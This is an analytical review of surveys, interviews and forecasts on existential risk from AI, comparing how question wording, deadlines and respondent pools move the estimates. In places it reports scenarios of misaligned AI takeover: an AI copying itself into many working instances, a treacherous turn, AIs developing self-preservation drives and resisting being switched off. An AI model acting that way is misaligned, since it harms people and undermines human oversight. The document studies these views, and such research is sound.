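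Some forecasters evidently think faster AI progress makes catastrophe more likely. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a different panel how likely it is that, by 2100, an AI catastrophe will kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert put the chance at 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Forecasters explained that rapid progress leaves society less time to adapt. But "slow" meant that AI in 2030 is merely a capable assistant, and "rapid" meant that it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The difference between those scenarios is much larger than the surprise of AI winning a medal five years earlier than expected.

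### Have the participants been asked again?

As far as published results show, only a few tournament participants have been asked for their forecasts again. The 11 sceptics in the 2023 project had all taken part in the tournament, and their median hardly moved in the months after GPT-4 appeared. Astral Codex Ten also mentions that the institute called back a few forecasters in May 2023 and that most kept their views, though this may refer to the same project. The organisers had picked the sceptics for their low estimates, so the sceptics' answers are weak evidence of how the other participants reacted.

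The 2026 figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a three-year survey that the institute launched in November 2025. Its definition of a catastrophe matches the tournament's, but its experts are a new group, so the difference between their 10% and the 12% that AI experts gave in 2022 isn't evidence that anyone changed their mind. The panel's superforecasters were more pessimistic than its experts about a much smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. They gave it a 70% chance, and the experts gave it 62%.

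The next batch of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

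## What have polls of the safety community found since 2023?

Safety researchers have continued to give high estimates of the risk, but polls since 2023 provide little information about which scenario they consider most likely. In February 2026, the median respondent to a survey of leaders in the field gave a 25% chance that humans would go extinct or permanently lose control of their future before 2100. Clarke and colleagues had asked safety researchers to divide the risk among a list of scenarios, but no other published poll since 2020 appears to have done this. Most organisers asked other questions, such as whether respondents agreed with a statement or where money and people should go.

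### Small polls in 2023

The highest estimates came from Conjecture (2023), an AI safety company in London that polled its own staff in April 2023 and received 23 responses. The company first asked how likely it was that people would be unable to control advanced AI systems and that this would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". It then asked how likely AI was to cause the same outcomes for any reason, including people using it to do harm.

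The median answer was 70% to the first question and 80% to the second. The means were lower, at 59% and 71%, because of some low answers, though nobody answered below 10%.

Dividing the two means (59% by 71%) gives about 83%, so the staff as a group attributed roughly five sixths of the risk to loss of control and the rest to misuse and other causes. This is approximate because a couple of people answered only one of the questions.

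Neither question had a deadline, though Conjecture suspected that most employees had this century in mind. The staff were also supposed to take future safety work into account, and the company expected that their answers would have been higher otherwise. Because all 23 respondents worked at one company, the poll is good evidence only of what people at Conjecture believed.

Later in 2023, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) sent a survey to 54 AI safety experts in connection with a meeting called the Meta Coordination Forum, and 19 replied. All of them were concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, but CEA didn't ask how likely a catastrophe was or what would cause it. It wanted advice on recruitment, on infrastructure, and on how much of the effective altruism movement's money and talent should go to AI safety over the following year or two. CEA asked respondents to assume that the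 share was then 30%, and their answers ranged from about 20% to 100%.

CEA advised readers to treat the results as the opinions of experts its experienced employees knew well, not of the whole field. CEA also runs the Summit on Existential Security, whose 2026 survey needs a similar warning.

Rethink Priorities gives the risk estimates from its 2022 survey only to people who request access and agree to its rules on sharing them, so there is no public figure to compare with the others.

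### What 17 experts thought could go wrong

The most common route to catastrophe in McLean's interviews was takeover by a misaligned AI. Seven of the 17 experts accepted some version of this scenario and two explicitly disagreed. The other eight may also have had views on it, because the interviews didn't all cover the same topics. McLean's counts are therefore minimums, and include only people who thought a view important enough to bring up.

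Adam Gleave, who runs the safety organisation FAR AI, answered the common objection that an AI couldn't do much because it is only a brain in a vat. Gleave argued that an AI with no more than Gleave's own abilities could copy itself, and that a thousand copies working constantly would outnumber most academic departments. Gleave guessed that the team behind Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, had no more than 100 people.

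Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thought that many of the assumptions behind the AI takeover story no longer held. In older versions, an AI causes disaster by following its instructions too literally, but language models usually understand what someone means by a few casual words. This is a good objection to stories in which the AI misunderstands what people want, but a weaker one to Bostrom's treacherous turn, in which the AI understands them perfectly well. Turner still considered a takeover possible if a person or a government ordered one.

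Nora Belrose, who led interpretability research at the open-source AI group EleutherAI, put the chance of an AI takeover at around 1%. Belrose was more worried about extreme inequality becoming permanent, and put the chance of that at about 5%. Most people can now contribute to the economy by working, which limits how poor the average person can get. If AI did every job better than humans, that limit might disappear, and whether the poorest got a share of the new wealth would depend on politics.

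Other interviewees described catastrophes in which nobody seizes power. Daniel Filan, then a doctoral student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, imagined AI systems running an economy that hardly needs people. Eventually it would stop making sense for humans to be in charge, and they would end up in something like a wildlife preserve. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor, worried that if AI systems were put into banking and law before they could reliably follow social and legal rules, people would stop trusting those institutions, as depositors do in a bank run. Hadfield thought the resulting economic collapse could be very hard to reverse, because there is no known method for building trust.

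Many of the experts were reluctant to commit to a story, and McLean often had to press them for one. Four leaned especially strongly towards thinking that events would be too complicated for a simple account. Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, expected the line between misalignment and misuse to blur, which would make it hard to answer any survey that lists them separately.

McLean also asked interviewees for probabilities. Many complained that the question was unhelpful, since a person could spend a career refining the number without making the world safer. Many also had little confidence in the figures they gave.

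Nobody from MIRI took part. McLean approached several people there, but none was available. Their absence mattered particularly because many of the interviewees criticised MIRI. When McLean published the results, one reader argued that the list of interviewees favoured people at the leading AI companies, Open Philanthropy, and groups close to it, who the reader thought were generally more optimistic than people at places like MIRI and Conjecture.

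Another reader doubted that it made sense to talk about a representative sample. The reader pointed out that this could mean giving an equal chance to everyone who has ever worked on AI safety, or giving more weight to influential people or to people whose judgement one respects. McLean had never claimed that the sample was representative. But the first reader's point matters to anyone using the results. Conjecture's staff had recently given a median of 70% for loss of control, so a list with several of them would probably have produced more support for the takeover scenario and less for its critics.

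### Support for a pause

AE Studio surveyed far more people in early 2024, but asked them less about existential catastrophe. It offered to donate $40 for each eligible respondent, meaning an alignment researcher with current grant funding. Most of the 125 or so who replied were under 30, and about 60% had been in the field for less than two years, though 18% led or helped lead an alignment organisation. None of those who named an employer worked at MIRI or Google DeepMind.

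After giving their own views on a series of statements, respondents predicted what the alignment community as a whole believed about each one.

More than 60% of respondents supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. Respondents generally didn't think current research was on track to solve alignment before anyone built AGI, but they were more hopeful about making significant progress by then than they expected their colleagues to be.

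Respondents also misjudged each other's views. Most did not expect AGI within five years, but they believed that most other alignment researchers did. They also expected the community to see safety research and work on making AI more capable as incompatible, but most respondents did not.

Support for a pause does not necessarily reflect how likely someone thinks a catastrophe is. Someone who puts the risk at 5% might want a pause because they consider even that chance of losing everything far too high, while someone who puts it at 50% might oppose a pause because they expect it to fail or to let less careful developers take the lead.

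AE Studio also trained a simple machine learning model to predict people's answers from their scores on personality and moral questionnaires. The most useful score for predicting support for a pause was how much a person valued individual liberty. This suggests that the 60% partly reflects people's politics, which is another reason to interpret it with caution. The model wasn't given people's estimates of how likely a catastrophe was, so the result doesn't show that liberty matters more than fear of AI.

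### A tool or an agent?

In the 2025 survey, Field asked 111 experts, most of them academics, to rate nine statements on a five-point scale. Field found that some of the answers were correlated.

One cluster, which Field calls "AI as a controllable tool", consists of the beliefs that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. People who agreed with these statements also tended to want AGI sooner. The other cluster, "AI as an uncontrollable agent", consists of the beliefs that advanced AIs will develop a drive to preserve themselves and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

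| Average agreement, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Drives for self-preservation will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
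| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The groups held similar views on whether AI systems will come to protect themselves, but differed much more on whether people could switch such a system off. A typical academic in the sample was unsure, while the safety researchers almost unanimously thought people might not be able to.

However, every average Field reports for the safety researchers is a whole number of sevenths (1.29 is 9/7, and 4.71 is 33/7), which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements. Most had also taken part in the Cambridge fellowship that supported Field's research.

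Many people don't fit neatly into either cluster of beliefs. Across the sample, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated. Those figures add up to 120%, so at least 20% must have agreed with both. Someone can consistently think that a danger is real but that people exaggerate it.

Field suspects that much of the scepticism comes from not knowing the safety literature. Among people familiar with scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors), only 15% thought we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. But the worry could also come first, since people already worried about AI have more reason to read about how to supervise it.

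In a small experiment within the survey, Field randomly assigned each participant one of four short texts, either one of three warnings about advanced technology or an ordinary news article about AI. Hardly anyone's ratings changed, whichever text they read. If people were sceptical merely because they had never encountered the arguments, the warnings should have changed at least some minds. But a few minutes of reading is a weak test, and it can't show how longer study would affect their views.

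### Broader panels on particular risks

Two studies from late 2025 asked AI experts about specific dangers, but neither was limited to people who work on safety. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) is based on interviews with 25 researchers from universities and leading AI companies in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. They worried that AI systems that improve AI could set off a feedback loop, though the academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that this would lead to explosive growth. Faster AI research could precede almost any of the scenarios in the 2020 survey, but it isn't itself a catastrophe.

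The other study was much larger. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) had 272 experts from around the world rate 24 risks over the five years to late 2030. The study used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers.

The experts estimated the probability that each risk would cause catastrophic harm if organisations and governments carried on as they were. They rated AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception or weapons design, as the most severe risk, with an average probability of catastrophe of 21.5%. The average was 16.6% for competition that leads companies or states to release unsafe systems. The five most severe risks also included extreme centralisation of power. Eighteen of the 24 risks had a probability of at least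 10%.

These numbers are startling for a five-year period, but Saeri and colleagues set the bar for a catastrophe far below extinction, at more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. A cyberattack that bankrupted several large companies and killed nobody could therefore qualify.

The percentages can't be read as shares of the total risk either, since eighteen risks at 10% each would add up to 180%. The total can exceed 100% because one disaster can count under several risks. If a company rushes out a model that then helps someone build a biological weapon, the same deaths count under competition, dangerous capabilities, and weapons.

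### The 2026 summit survey

The best recent evidence on what leaders of the field believe is a survey of attendees at the 2026 Summit on Existential Security. The organisers ran it in February 2026, before the meeting, and published results for the 59 attendees who agreed to share their answers. They describe the attendees as leaders and key thinkers in the AI safety and existential risk communities.

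The main question was how likely human extinction or permanent disempowerment was before 2100. The median answer was 25% and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. Answers between 20% and 29% were the most common, but a second group answered 50% or more, and nine people (15%) answered at least 70%.

The question did not mention AI, so the 25% is an estimate of the risk from all causes. Most attendees probably had AI in mind, given what they work on, but the survey can't show how much AI contributed to each answer. One respondent thought full extinction would be hard to bring about and had mostly been thinking of indirect effects of new technology, such as a nuclear war after civilisation collapses.

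Respondents also disagreed about what counts as disempowerment. One would not apply the term to a future on which humans' considered preferences still had a major influence, even if humans as we know them no longer existed. Another counted only futures in which humanity had lost control and few or none of its values survived, and excluded cases where people deliberately empower a successor species that shares many human values. A third put the probability of extinction below 10% and that of permanent disempowerment much higher, but added that disempowerment might not make the future bad. A fourth wondered how much control most people have over their own lives even today.

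These readings can change an answer a lot. A respondent might see a 10% chance of extinction, a 15% chance that AI systems with alien values take control, and a 15% chance that people willingly hand power to AI systems that share their values. She should answer 40% if she counts every permanent loss of control, but 25% if she leaves out the voluntary handover.

The organisers also asked when AGI would arrive, defining it as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of this by 2033. Some said they would have given earlier dates for office work alone, since they expected robots to take longer.

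People who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher estimates of the risk, but the correlation was weak (−0.25). Expected dates account for only about 6% of the variation in risk estimates (0.25²). In a sample of 59, a correlation at least this strong would appear by chance about one time in 18 if the two were unrelated.

### Where attendees wanted more resources

The organisers then asked whether the community should direct more or fewer resources to various risks, on a scale from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more"). AI-enabled human takeover, in which a person or group uses AI to seize lasting, illegitimate power, had the highest average, +0.78. Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted more work on it. Work on "better futures", meaning how good the future is if humanity survives, averaged +0.51. Misaligned AI takeover averaged −0.14.

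That last score surprised the organisers, but it is very close to zero. The average of the 59 answers was −0.14, so the result would have been neutral if about eight people had each answered one step higher. It also combines two groups that disagreed. Respondents who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more resources for misaligned takeover, while those who expected it later leaned substantially towards fewer. The organisers did not report why, but perhaps people with early dates think too little time is left to solve alignment at the present pace, and the others trust the researchers already working on it to finish.

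None of these scores is an estimate of how likely a scenario is. The organisers asked about changes to present spending, and the best use of an extra researcher depends on how many people are already working on a problem as well as on its size. Suppose a respondent gives misaligned takeover a 15% chance and human takeover 5%, and that 90 people work on the first and 10 on the second. Each new person usually achieves less than the one before. A simple way to allow for this is to divide the risk by the number of people already working on it:

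Misaligned AI takeover: 15 ÷ 90 ≈ 0.17

AI-enabled human takeover: 5 ÷ 10 = 0.50

With these invented numbers, an extra person does three times as much good working on human takeover, even though the respondent thinks misaligned takeover is three times as likely. She would therefore reasonably ask for more resources for human takeover.

Several attendees said they had reasoned this way. One considered all the listed problems extremely important and had mainly marked the neglected ones. Another wanted less spending on AI-enabled bioterrorism because national security agencies were likely to deal with it anyway, whereas those agencies might themselves be a source of authoritarian rule. A third favoured work on human takeover partly because politicians and the public might find it easier to understand.

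When attendees could choose up to three fields that most needed significantly more resources, only 15% chose technical AI safety research, which came tenth out of 14. Advocacy was among the most popular choices, as was policy and governance. Someone who believes misaligned AI is by far the greatest danger could still choose advocacy, for example because they want the public to demand a slowdown.

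Respondents may not have agreed on what they were scoring. A commenter named Jan pointed out that some probably imagined the community growing and asked for more of everything. Others may have imagined dividing a fixed budget, where they had to give some items negative scores to fund increases elsewhere. A negative score from them for misaligned takeover could simply mean that it was the largest item in the budget.

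### Who came, and what had they read?

Jan objected mainly to the process. The organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, then given them memos by some of the most prominent people in that circle. Several of the memos argued for more work on AI-enabled human takeover. The organisers then polled the attendees and presented the results as the views of leaders in the field. Jan guessed that the people invited represented perhaps 30% of the thinking on AI safety and existential risk.

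The organiser who replied accepted that the agenda had included talks on human takeover, that some of the most popular memos stressed it, and that some people had answered the survey after reading them. But the organisers had highlighted particular memos only at the start, and soon began ranking them by attendees' votes, in which memos on the risks from aligned AI did very well. The organiser also thought it likely that many people had filled in the survey before they read much, though without full data on this, and that many had considered these questions long before the summit.

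The votes don't show whether the memos changed people's views, because a memo can be popular with people who already agreed with it or with people it persuaded. A comparison of early and late answers would be more informative, but the organisers have not published one. The objection about the memos applies mostly to the scores for resources. Reading about human takeover could easily make someone want more work on it, but there is less reason to think that it produced the 25%.

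The objection about invitations applies to every result. Another commenter listed five groups outside the circle Jan had described, including MIRI, the campaigners of Pause AI, academic machine learning researchers and people at Anthropic. An attendee replied that about two and a half of the five were decently represented. The commenter who listed the groups was more concerned about the event's size, because only a few people in each group lead its thinking and an average over 59 attendees mixes them with many others. A further reader noted that people who expect AGI to be far off have less reason to become safety leaders, so the attendees' forecasts for AGI are probably too early.

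## How much does the wording of the question move the answer?

Wording can change the answer enormously when people have hardly thought about the subject. In one experiment, a change in wording lowered the public's median estimate of extinction risk from 5% to about 1 in 15 million. Machine learning researchers' answers seem to vary less, with medians of 5% and 10% on similar questions. None of the main surveys of safety researchers gave different wordings to randomly chosen respondents. These surveys also asked about different events, so their results could differ even if all the respondents agreed.

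### What each question counts

| Question | Outcome | Cause | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 survey | Extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life, or permanent and drastic loss of its potential | AI, including any catastrophe that better decisions about AI would have avoided | None, or 50 years in a second version | 10%, or 5% within 50 years |
| May 2021 survey, research question | A future drastically less valuable than it could have been | Too little technical safety research | None | 20% |
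| May 2021 survey, misalignment question | The same | AI systems not doing what the people deploying them wanted | None | 30% |
| Tournament, catastrophe | More than 10% of humans die within five years | AI | 2100 (also 2030 and 2050) | AI experts 12%, superforecasters 2.13% |
| Tournament, extinction | Fewer than 5,000 people left | AI | 2100 (also 2030 and 2050) | AI experts 3%, superforecasters 0.38% |
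| 2026 summit survey | Human extinction or permanent disempowerment | Any | Before 2100 | 25% |

Some of these events contain others. If A can't happen without B also happening, A can't be the more probable of the two:

P(B) = P(A) + P(B happens without A) ≥ P(A)

An AI catastrophe within 50 years is also an AI catastrophe at some time, so anyone who gave the first a 5% chance in 2020 had to give the second at least 5% to be consistent. If the same people answer both questions and all of them are consistent, the median for the second will be at least as high as the median for the first.

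The tournament's superforecasters passed this test. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that they put extinction from any cause by 2100 at 1% and a catastrophe from any cause at 9%, both higher than their figures for AI alone. But one participant recalled others who thought an event was more likely to happen by 2030 than by 2050.

Any extinction under the tournament's definition would also count as a catastrophe, even if people died out slowly because they stopped having children. There are about 16 five-year periods between 2022 and 2100. If at most 10% of the people alive at the start of each period died during it, at least 0.9¹⁶, or 18.5%, of the original eight billion would still be alive at the end. That is nearly 1.5 billion people, far more than the extinction threshold of 5,000.

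The 2020 and 2026 surveys asked about a broader set of outcomes, which includes nearly every case of extinction by AI before 2100. (The exceptions are unusual, such as a few thousand survivors who rebuild everything.) The tournament experts' 3% is therefore compatible with both the 10% and the 25%, though the groups may still have disagreed. A summit attendee who answered 25% might have put extinction by AI at 20% or at 1%.

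The May 2021 question about misalignment had a higher median answer than the broader 2020 question, but different people answered the two surveys, so the difference doesn't mean that anyone contradicted themselves.

The rule can't order the 2020 and 2026 questions, because each counts futures that the other leaves out:

- In 2060, an engineered plague that has nothing to do with AI kills everyone. This counts in 2026, but counts in 2020 only if better use of AI would have prevented it.
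- In 2080, people willingly and permanently hand control to AI systems that share their values, and the future goes well. This counts only in 2026, and some attendees would have excluded it even then.
- In 2150, a hostile AI wipes out humanity. This counts only in 2020.
- Humans stay in charge for ever but use AI so badly that they waste most of their potential. This also counts only in 2020.

One person could therefore give either question the higher probability without any inconsistency.

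We can roughly estimate how much of the summit's 25% is due to AI from the expert panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed in May and June 2026. Its median member attributed 67% of the risk of a global catastrophe this century to AI if AI progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow. Applied to the summit's median, those shares would give about 17% and 7.5%. The summit's attendees would probably have attributed more to AI than the panel did, and the panel was considering mass deaths, not loss of control.

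### Moving the deadline

The 50-year version of the 2020 question ran until 2070, while the tournament and the summit survey went up to 2100. To compare them, we have to guess what the 2020 respondents would have said about the extra 30 years. The simplest assumption is that the risk is the same every year. If that yearly risk is h, the chance of getting through 50 years without a catastrophe is (1 − h)⁵⁰. The median respondent's 5% implies that this chance is 95%:

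(1 − h)⁵⁰ = 0.95, so h ≈ 0.1%

(1 − h)⁸⁰ = 0.95^(80/50) ≈ 0.92

So a 5% risk over 50 years becomes about 8% over 80 years. The later deadline accounts for only three points of the 20-point gap between 5% and the summit's 25%.

But the 2020 respondents evidently didn't believe that the risk is constant. Their median estimate for a catastrophe at any time was 10%, whereas with a constant risk the total would pass 10% after about 103 years and keep rising towards 100%. They had good reasons to reject the assumption. An AI system can't take over the world before someone has built one capable of it. Once such systems exist, people may lose control of them fairly soon or learn to keep them safe for good. On this view, the yearly risk starts near zero, peaks and then falls. Someone who expects the peak in the 2080s should add far more than three points for the extra 30 years, while someone who expects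 the danger to end by 2060 should add almost nothing.

Forecasts for several deadlines don't fit a constant yearly risk either, so assuming one to convert between deadlines can give a figure that is too low or too high. The tournament's superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.01% by 2030. At a constant risk, that would become about 0.1% by 2100, but they forecast 2.13%, about 20 times as much. In the 2026 panel, the experts' median forecasts were 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100 if AI progress is rapid. At a constant risk, the 5% would have grown to more than 14% by 2100, so these experts apparently expected the yearly risk to fall after mid-century.

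### Odds instead of percentages

Alongside the tournament, the institute surveyed 912 college graduates. They gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample first read ten examples of probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from a lightning strike in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming a US president (1 in 10 million). They then estimated each risk by completing the phrase "1 in X".

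| Median estimate by 2100 | In percent | As "1 in X", after the examples |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million |
| Extinction caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million |

The first estimate fell by a factor of 750,000 and the second by a factor of 600,000.

The odds format seems to have produced answers that are much too low, so 1 in 15 million shouldn't be taken as the public's real estimate. Both groups in the tournament put the risk of extinction from natural causes alone, such as asteroids, at about 0.004%, or 1 in 25,000. Total risk can't be lower than the risk from natural causes, so anyone who accepts that figure has to reject an answer 600 times smaller. This doesn't show that the 5% answer is right.

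Readers of the tournament report disagreed about the cause, because the institute had changed two things at once. One reader thought that people who see a percent sign look for a number between 1 and 99. Another suspected the examples, since most people who have just read how rare deaths by lightning are would hesitate to call the end of humanity more likely. The first reader replied that odds make people think of lotteries even without examples. To this reader, 0.1% sounds low and "1 in a thousand" sounds high, although they are equal.

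The second reader proposed a way to test whether the examples or the number format matters more. One group would see rare events written as percentages, such as 0.00001% for a newborn becoming president. The other would see ordinary events written as odds, such as 1 in 6 for rolling a five and 1 in 100 for dying in a car accident. The first group should give lower estimates if the examples matter more, and the second group should if the format does.

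People disagree about whether experts would react the same way. An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, said that the size of the effect had surprised the team, but that the effect probably mattered less in the tournament because most of the experts already had views on these risks and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A reader objected that a smaller effect could still be large. For example, if the new format lowered superforecasters' estimates by a factor of 1,000 and experts' by a factor of 10,000, the experts' 3% for extinction by AI would become 0.0003%, slightly below the superforecasters' 0.00038%, and the best-known disagreement in the tournament would disappear.

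These factors are invented, and the second seems far too large for people who work on AI safety. A researcher who believes the risk is 30% would write about "1 in 3" in the odds format, and lightning statistics seem unlikely to persuade them to write "1 in 30,000" instead. The wording is more likely to sway people who think the risk is small but have no idea how small, which describes many superforecasters better than it describes Bensinger's respondents.

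Tournament participants also saw other people's estimates. The background material on AI listed seven earlier forecasts and surveys, four of which gave exactly 5%. One reader suspected that this had kept the experts close to 5%. A participant who put extinction by AI at 22% thought that others had treated the two best-known estimates in the material, from Ord and Carlsmith, as the most alarming answers a sensible person could give. This may have pulled some high estimates down. The listed estimates can't have influenced the superforecasters much, since their median was below 0.5%. The 33 options in the 2020 survey raise a similar worry, because they too gave respondents an idea of what a normal answer was.

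### Four questions for machine learning researchers

The best evidence on how professionals respond to wording comes from AI Impacts, a research group that surveyed machine learning researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Few of these researchers specialise in safety, but the organisers randomly assigned them different wordings so that differences in the answers would reflect the wording rather than the respondents.

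In 2023, 2,778 researchers took part in the survey, about 15% of those invited. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says each received a question about "extremely bad outcomes (e.g. human extinction)" and one of three versions of another question. All three versions asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". One asked about future AI advances causing this, another about human inability to control advanced AI causing it, and the third about future AI advances causing it within 100 years.

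| Median answer | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad outcomes, such as extinction | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | – | 5% | 5% |
| Inability to control AI causes it | – | 10% | 10% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | – | – | 5% |

The figures are close together, but one of them breaks the rule that an event can't be more probable than a broader event that includes it. If people can't control an AI system and it wipes them out, AI advances have caused their extinction. The question about control therefore describes the narrower event, yet its median was twice as high in both years. The most likely explanation is that it gives respondents a specific account of how the disaster happens, while "AI advances" leaves them to imagine one. A specific account can seem more probable than the broader category it belongs to.

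Conjecture asked its staff almost the same two questions. Their median answers were 70% for loss of control and 80% for any cause, so the broader question got the higher number, as it should. But the staff answered both questions, one after the other, and could see that the second included the first, while each AI Impacts respondent saw only one version.

The gap between medians of 5% and 10% may also overstate the difference in opinion. People like round numbers, and if many answer exactly 5% or exactly 10%, a small shift in opinion can move the median from one to the other. For the same reason, the median can stay at 5% for seven years even if opinions change considerably.

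The 100-year deadline made no visible difference to the answers. Perhaps these researchers think nearly all the danger falls within the next 100 years, or they paid little attention to the time limit. As AI Impacts reasons, a 5% risk within a century logically implies at least a 5% risk overall, but the answers about control show that respondents who see only one question don't always reason this way.

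The organisers doubt that people who say 5% mean something far smaller, although the odds experiment might suggest it. Someone whose real estimate is one in a million, but who feels obliged to enter a whole number, would naturally enter 0 or 1. Many respondents also gave 10% or 50%, which can hardly be attempts to express a tiny number. Those who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines had had more time to notice if they were exaggerating, yet their answers were similar to everyone else's or somewhat higher. These are good arguments about the median, but AI Impacts accepts that many answers of 0% and 1% may stand for tiny fractions of a percent.

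### Does asking about extinction create the worry?

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey after reading the questions. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them were written from the point of view of an "AI-doomer". To answer some of them, respondents had to assume that someone will eventually build a machine better than humans at every task, which not every researcher accepts. He argued that almost any result from such questions could support an alarming conclusion. He also doubted that most respondents had analyzed the risk carefully.

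Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey but later regretted it. He complained that it invited speculation about extinction without specifying how extinction would happen.

Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replied that it matters whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should find out. The organisers also point out that their invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress. Half of the respondents rated everyday dangers such as misinformation and inequality before the survey mentioned extinction. About 95% of those who answered anything reached the last page, so few people can have quit because of the questions.

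Dietterich's complaint about the assumption is fair for the questions that contain it, but none of the three versions of the extinction question does. His doubt about careful analysis is harder to answer, and AI Impacts itself advises readers to treat the figures as rough estimates. Adding detail to address Van Erven's criticism might have produced more alarming results, since the version that comes closest to naming a mechanism, the one about control, got the highest median.

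The absence of people who object to the survey and stay away, as Dietterich did, could also raise the median. In 2024 AI Impacts let people who declined to take part say why. Only 12 did, and two of them mentioned wanting to prevent effects they expected from such research, among other motives. Taken at face value, this suggests that about 10% of nonrespondents have reasons of this kind, though the organisers think that unlikely.

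We can work out how much even 10% would matter. Of every 100 people invited in 2023, 85 didn't reply, so about 8.5 would be objectors. Suppose that all of them would have answered 0%, and that everyone else who stayed away thinks like the people who replied. The median for all 100 would then be the answer that is now about 45% of the way up the ranking:

(50 − 8.5) ÷ (100 − 8.5) ≈ 0.45

According to AI Impacts, the answer at that point is still 5%, so even that many objectors wouldn't have changed the result. However, 12 replies are very few to base any figure on.

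The FAQ describes the results of the 2024 survey as "coming soon", so the 2023 medians are the latest it gives.

### Why only 3% named existential risk

An open question doesn't prompt respondents to think about extinction. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) report a survey from June and July 2024 that asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They sorted 3,718 written answers into categories. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and the impact on jobs. Existential risk accounted for 3.4%.

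The 3.4% doesn't contradict the 5% from AI Impacts, because the 3.4% is a share of people and the 5% is a median probability. Neither figure can be worked out from the other. If 100 researchers all see a 5% chance of extinction and a 90% chance that AI will fill elections with false news, they may all worry most about the false news. Nobody would then name existential risk, although the median probability of extinction would be 5%. If instead three researchers are sure that AI will kill everyone and the other 97 are sure that it won't, 3% would name existential risk and the median probability would be zero.

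The 3.4% figure for existential risk also depends on how the team drew its categories. Separate categories covered alignment and control (4.0% of answers), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%). One answer could belong to as many as three categories, so the five together cover somewhere between 4% and 12% of respondents. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, concedes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story", partly because a larger group worried about control or alignment. Karanam also found that few of the people who wrote about misuse explained what kind they meant, so their concerns may have ranged from spam to biological weapons.

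O'Donovan and colleagues object that AI Impacts, by asking researchers for probabilities, treats them as if they had special knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain and varied their views are. AI Impacts replies that their survey had a response rate of only 4%, compared with its own 15%. O'Donovan and colleagues report a rate of 7.6%, which counts all 7,595 people who started the survey, but they analysed 4,260 responses from 99,516 invitations, or 4.3%.

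Answers to the open question still give some reason not to rely too heavily on the 5% estimate. A 5% chance that eight billion people die amounts to 400 million expected deaths, and someone who had thought this through might well call it their greatest worry. Most researchers apparently don't reason this way about their estimates, or don't hold them very firmly. Among those who considered AGI inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who didn't.

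## Can the scenario categories be matched from one survey to the next?

The categories match only roughly, not closely enough to measure change. The three 2020 options about misaligned AI correspond fairly well to a single category in the 2026 summit survey, but that survey splits both misuse and "other" into several categories. The number of options on a list also affects how people answer, so a scenario's share can rise or fall between surveys even if nobody changes their mind.

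### Matching the lists

Clarke and colleagues offered six options, counting "other", and asked for probabilities, whereas the summit organisers asked where resources should go. Their write-up, *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, discusses five categories: misaligned AI takeover, AI-enabled human takeover, AI-enabled bioterrorism, better futures, and digital sentience (the possibility that AI systems have experiences that matter morally). One respondent counted digital sentience as part of better futures, so even these five overlap.

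Other organisers divided the subject in yet other ways. The first question in *Predict responses to the "existential risk from AI" survey* names too little technical safety research as the cause, which could lead to disaster through several of the 2020 scenarios. Conjecture asked about loss of control and then about all causes together. Saeri and colleagues had experts rate 24 risks, some of which are causes of others.

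| Option in 2020 | Closest category at the 2026 summit | Closest category elsewhere | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
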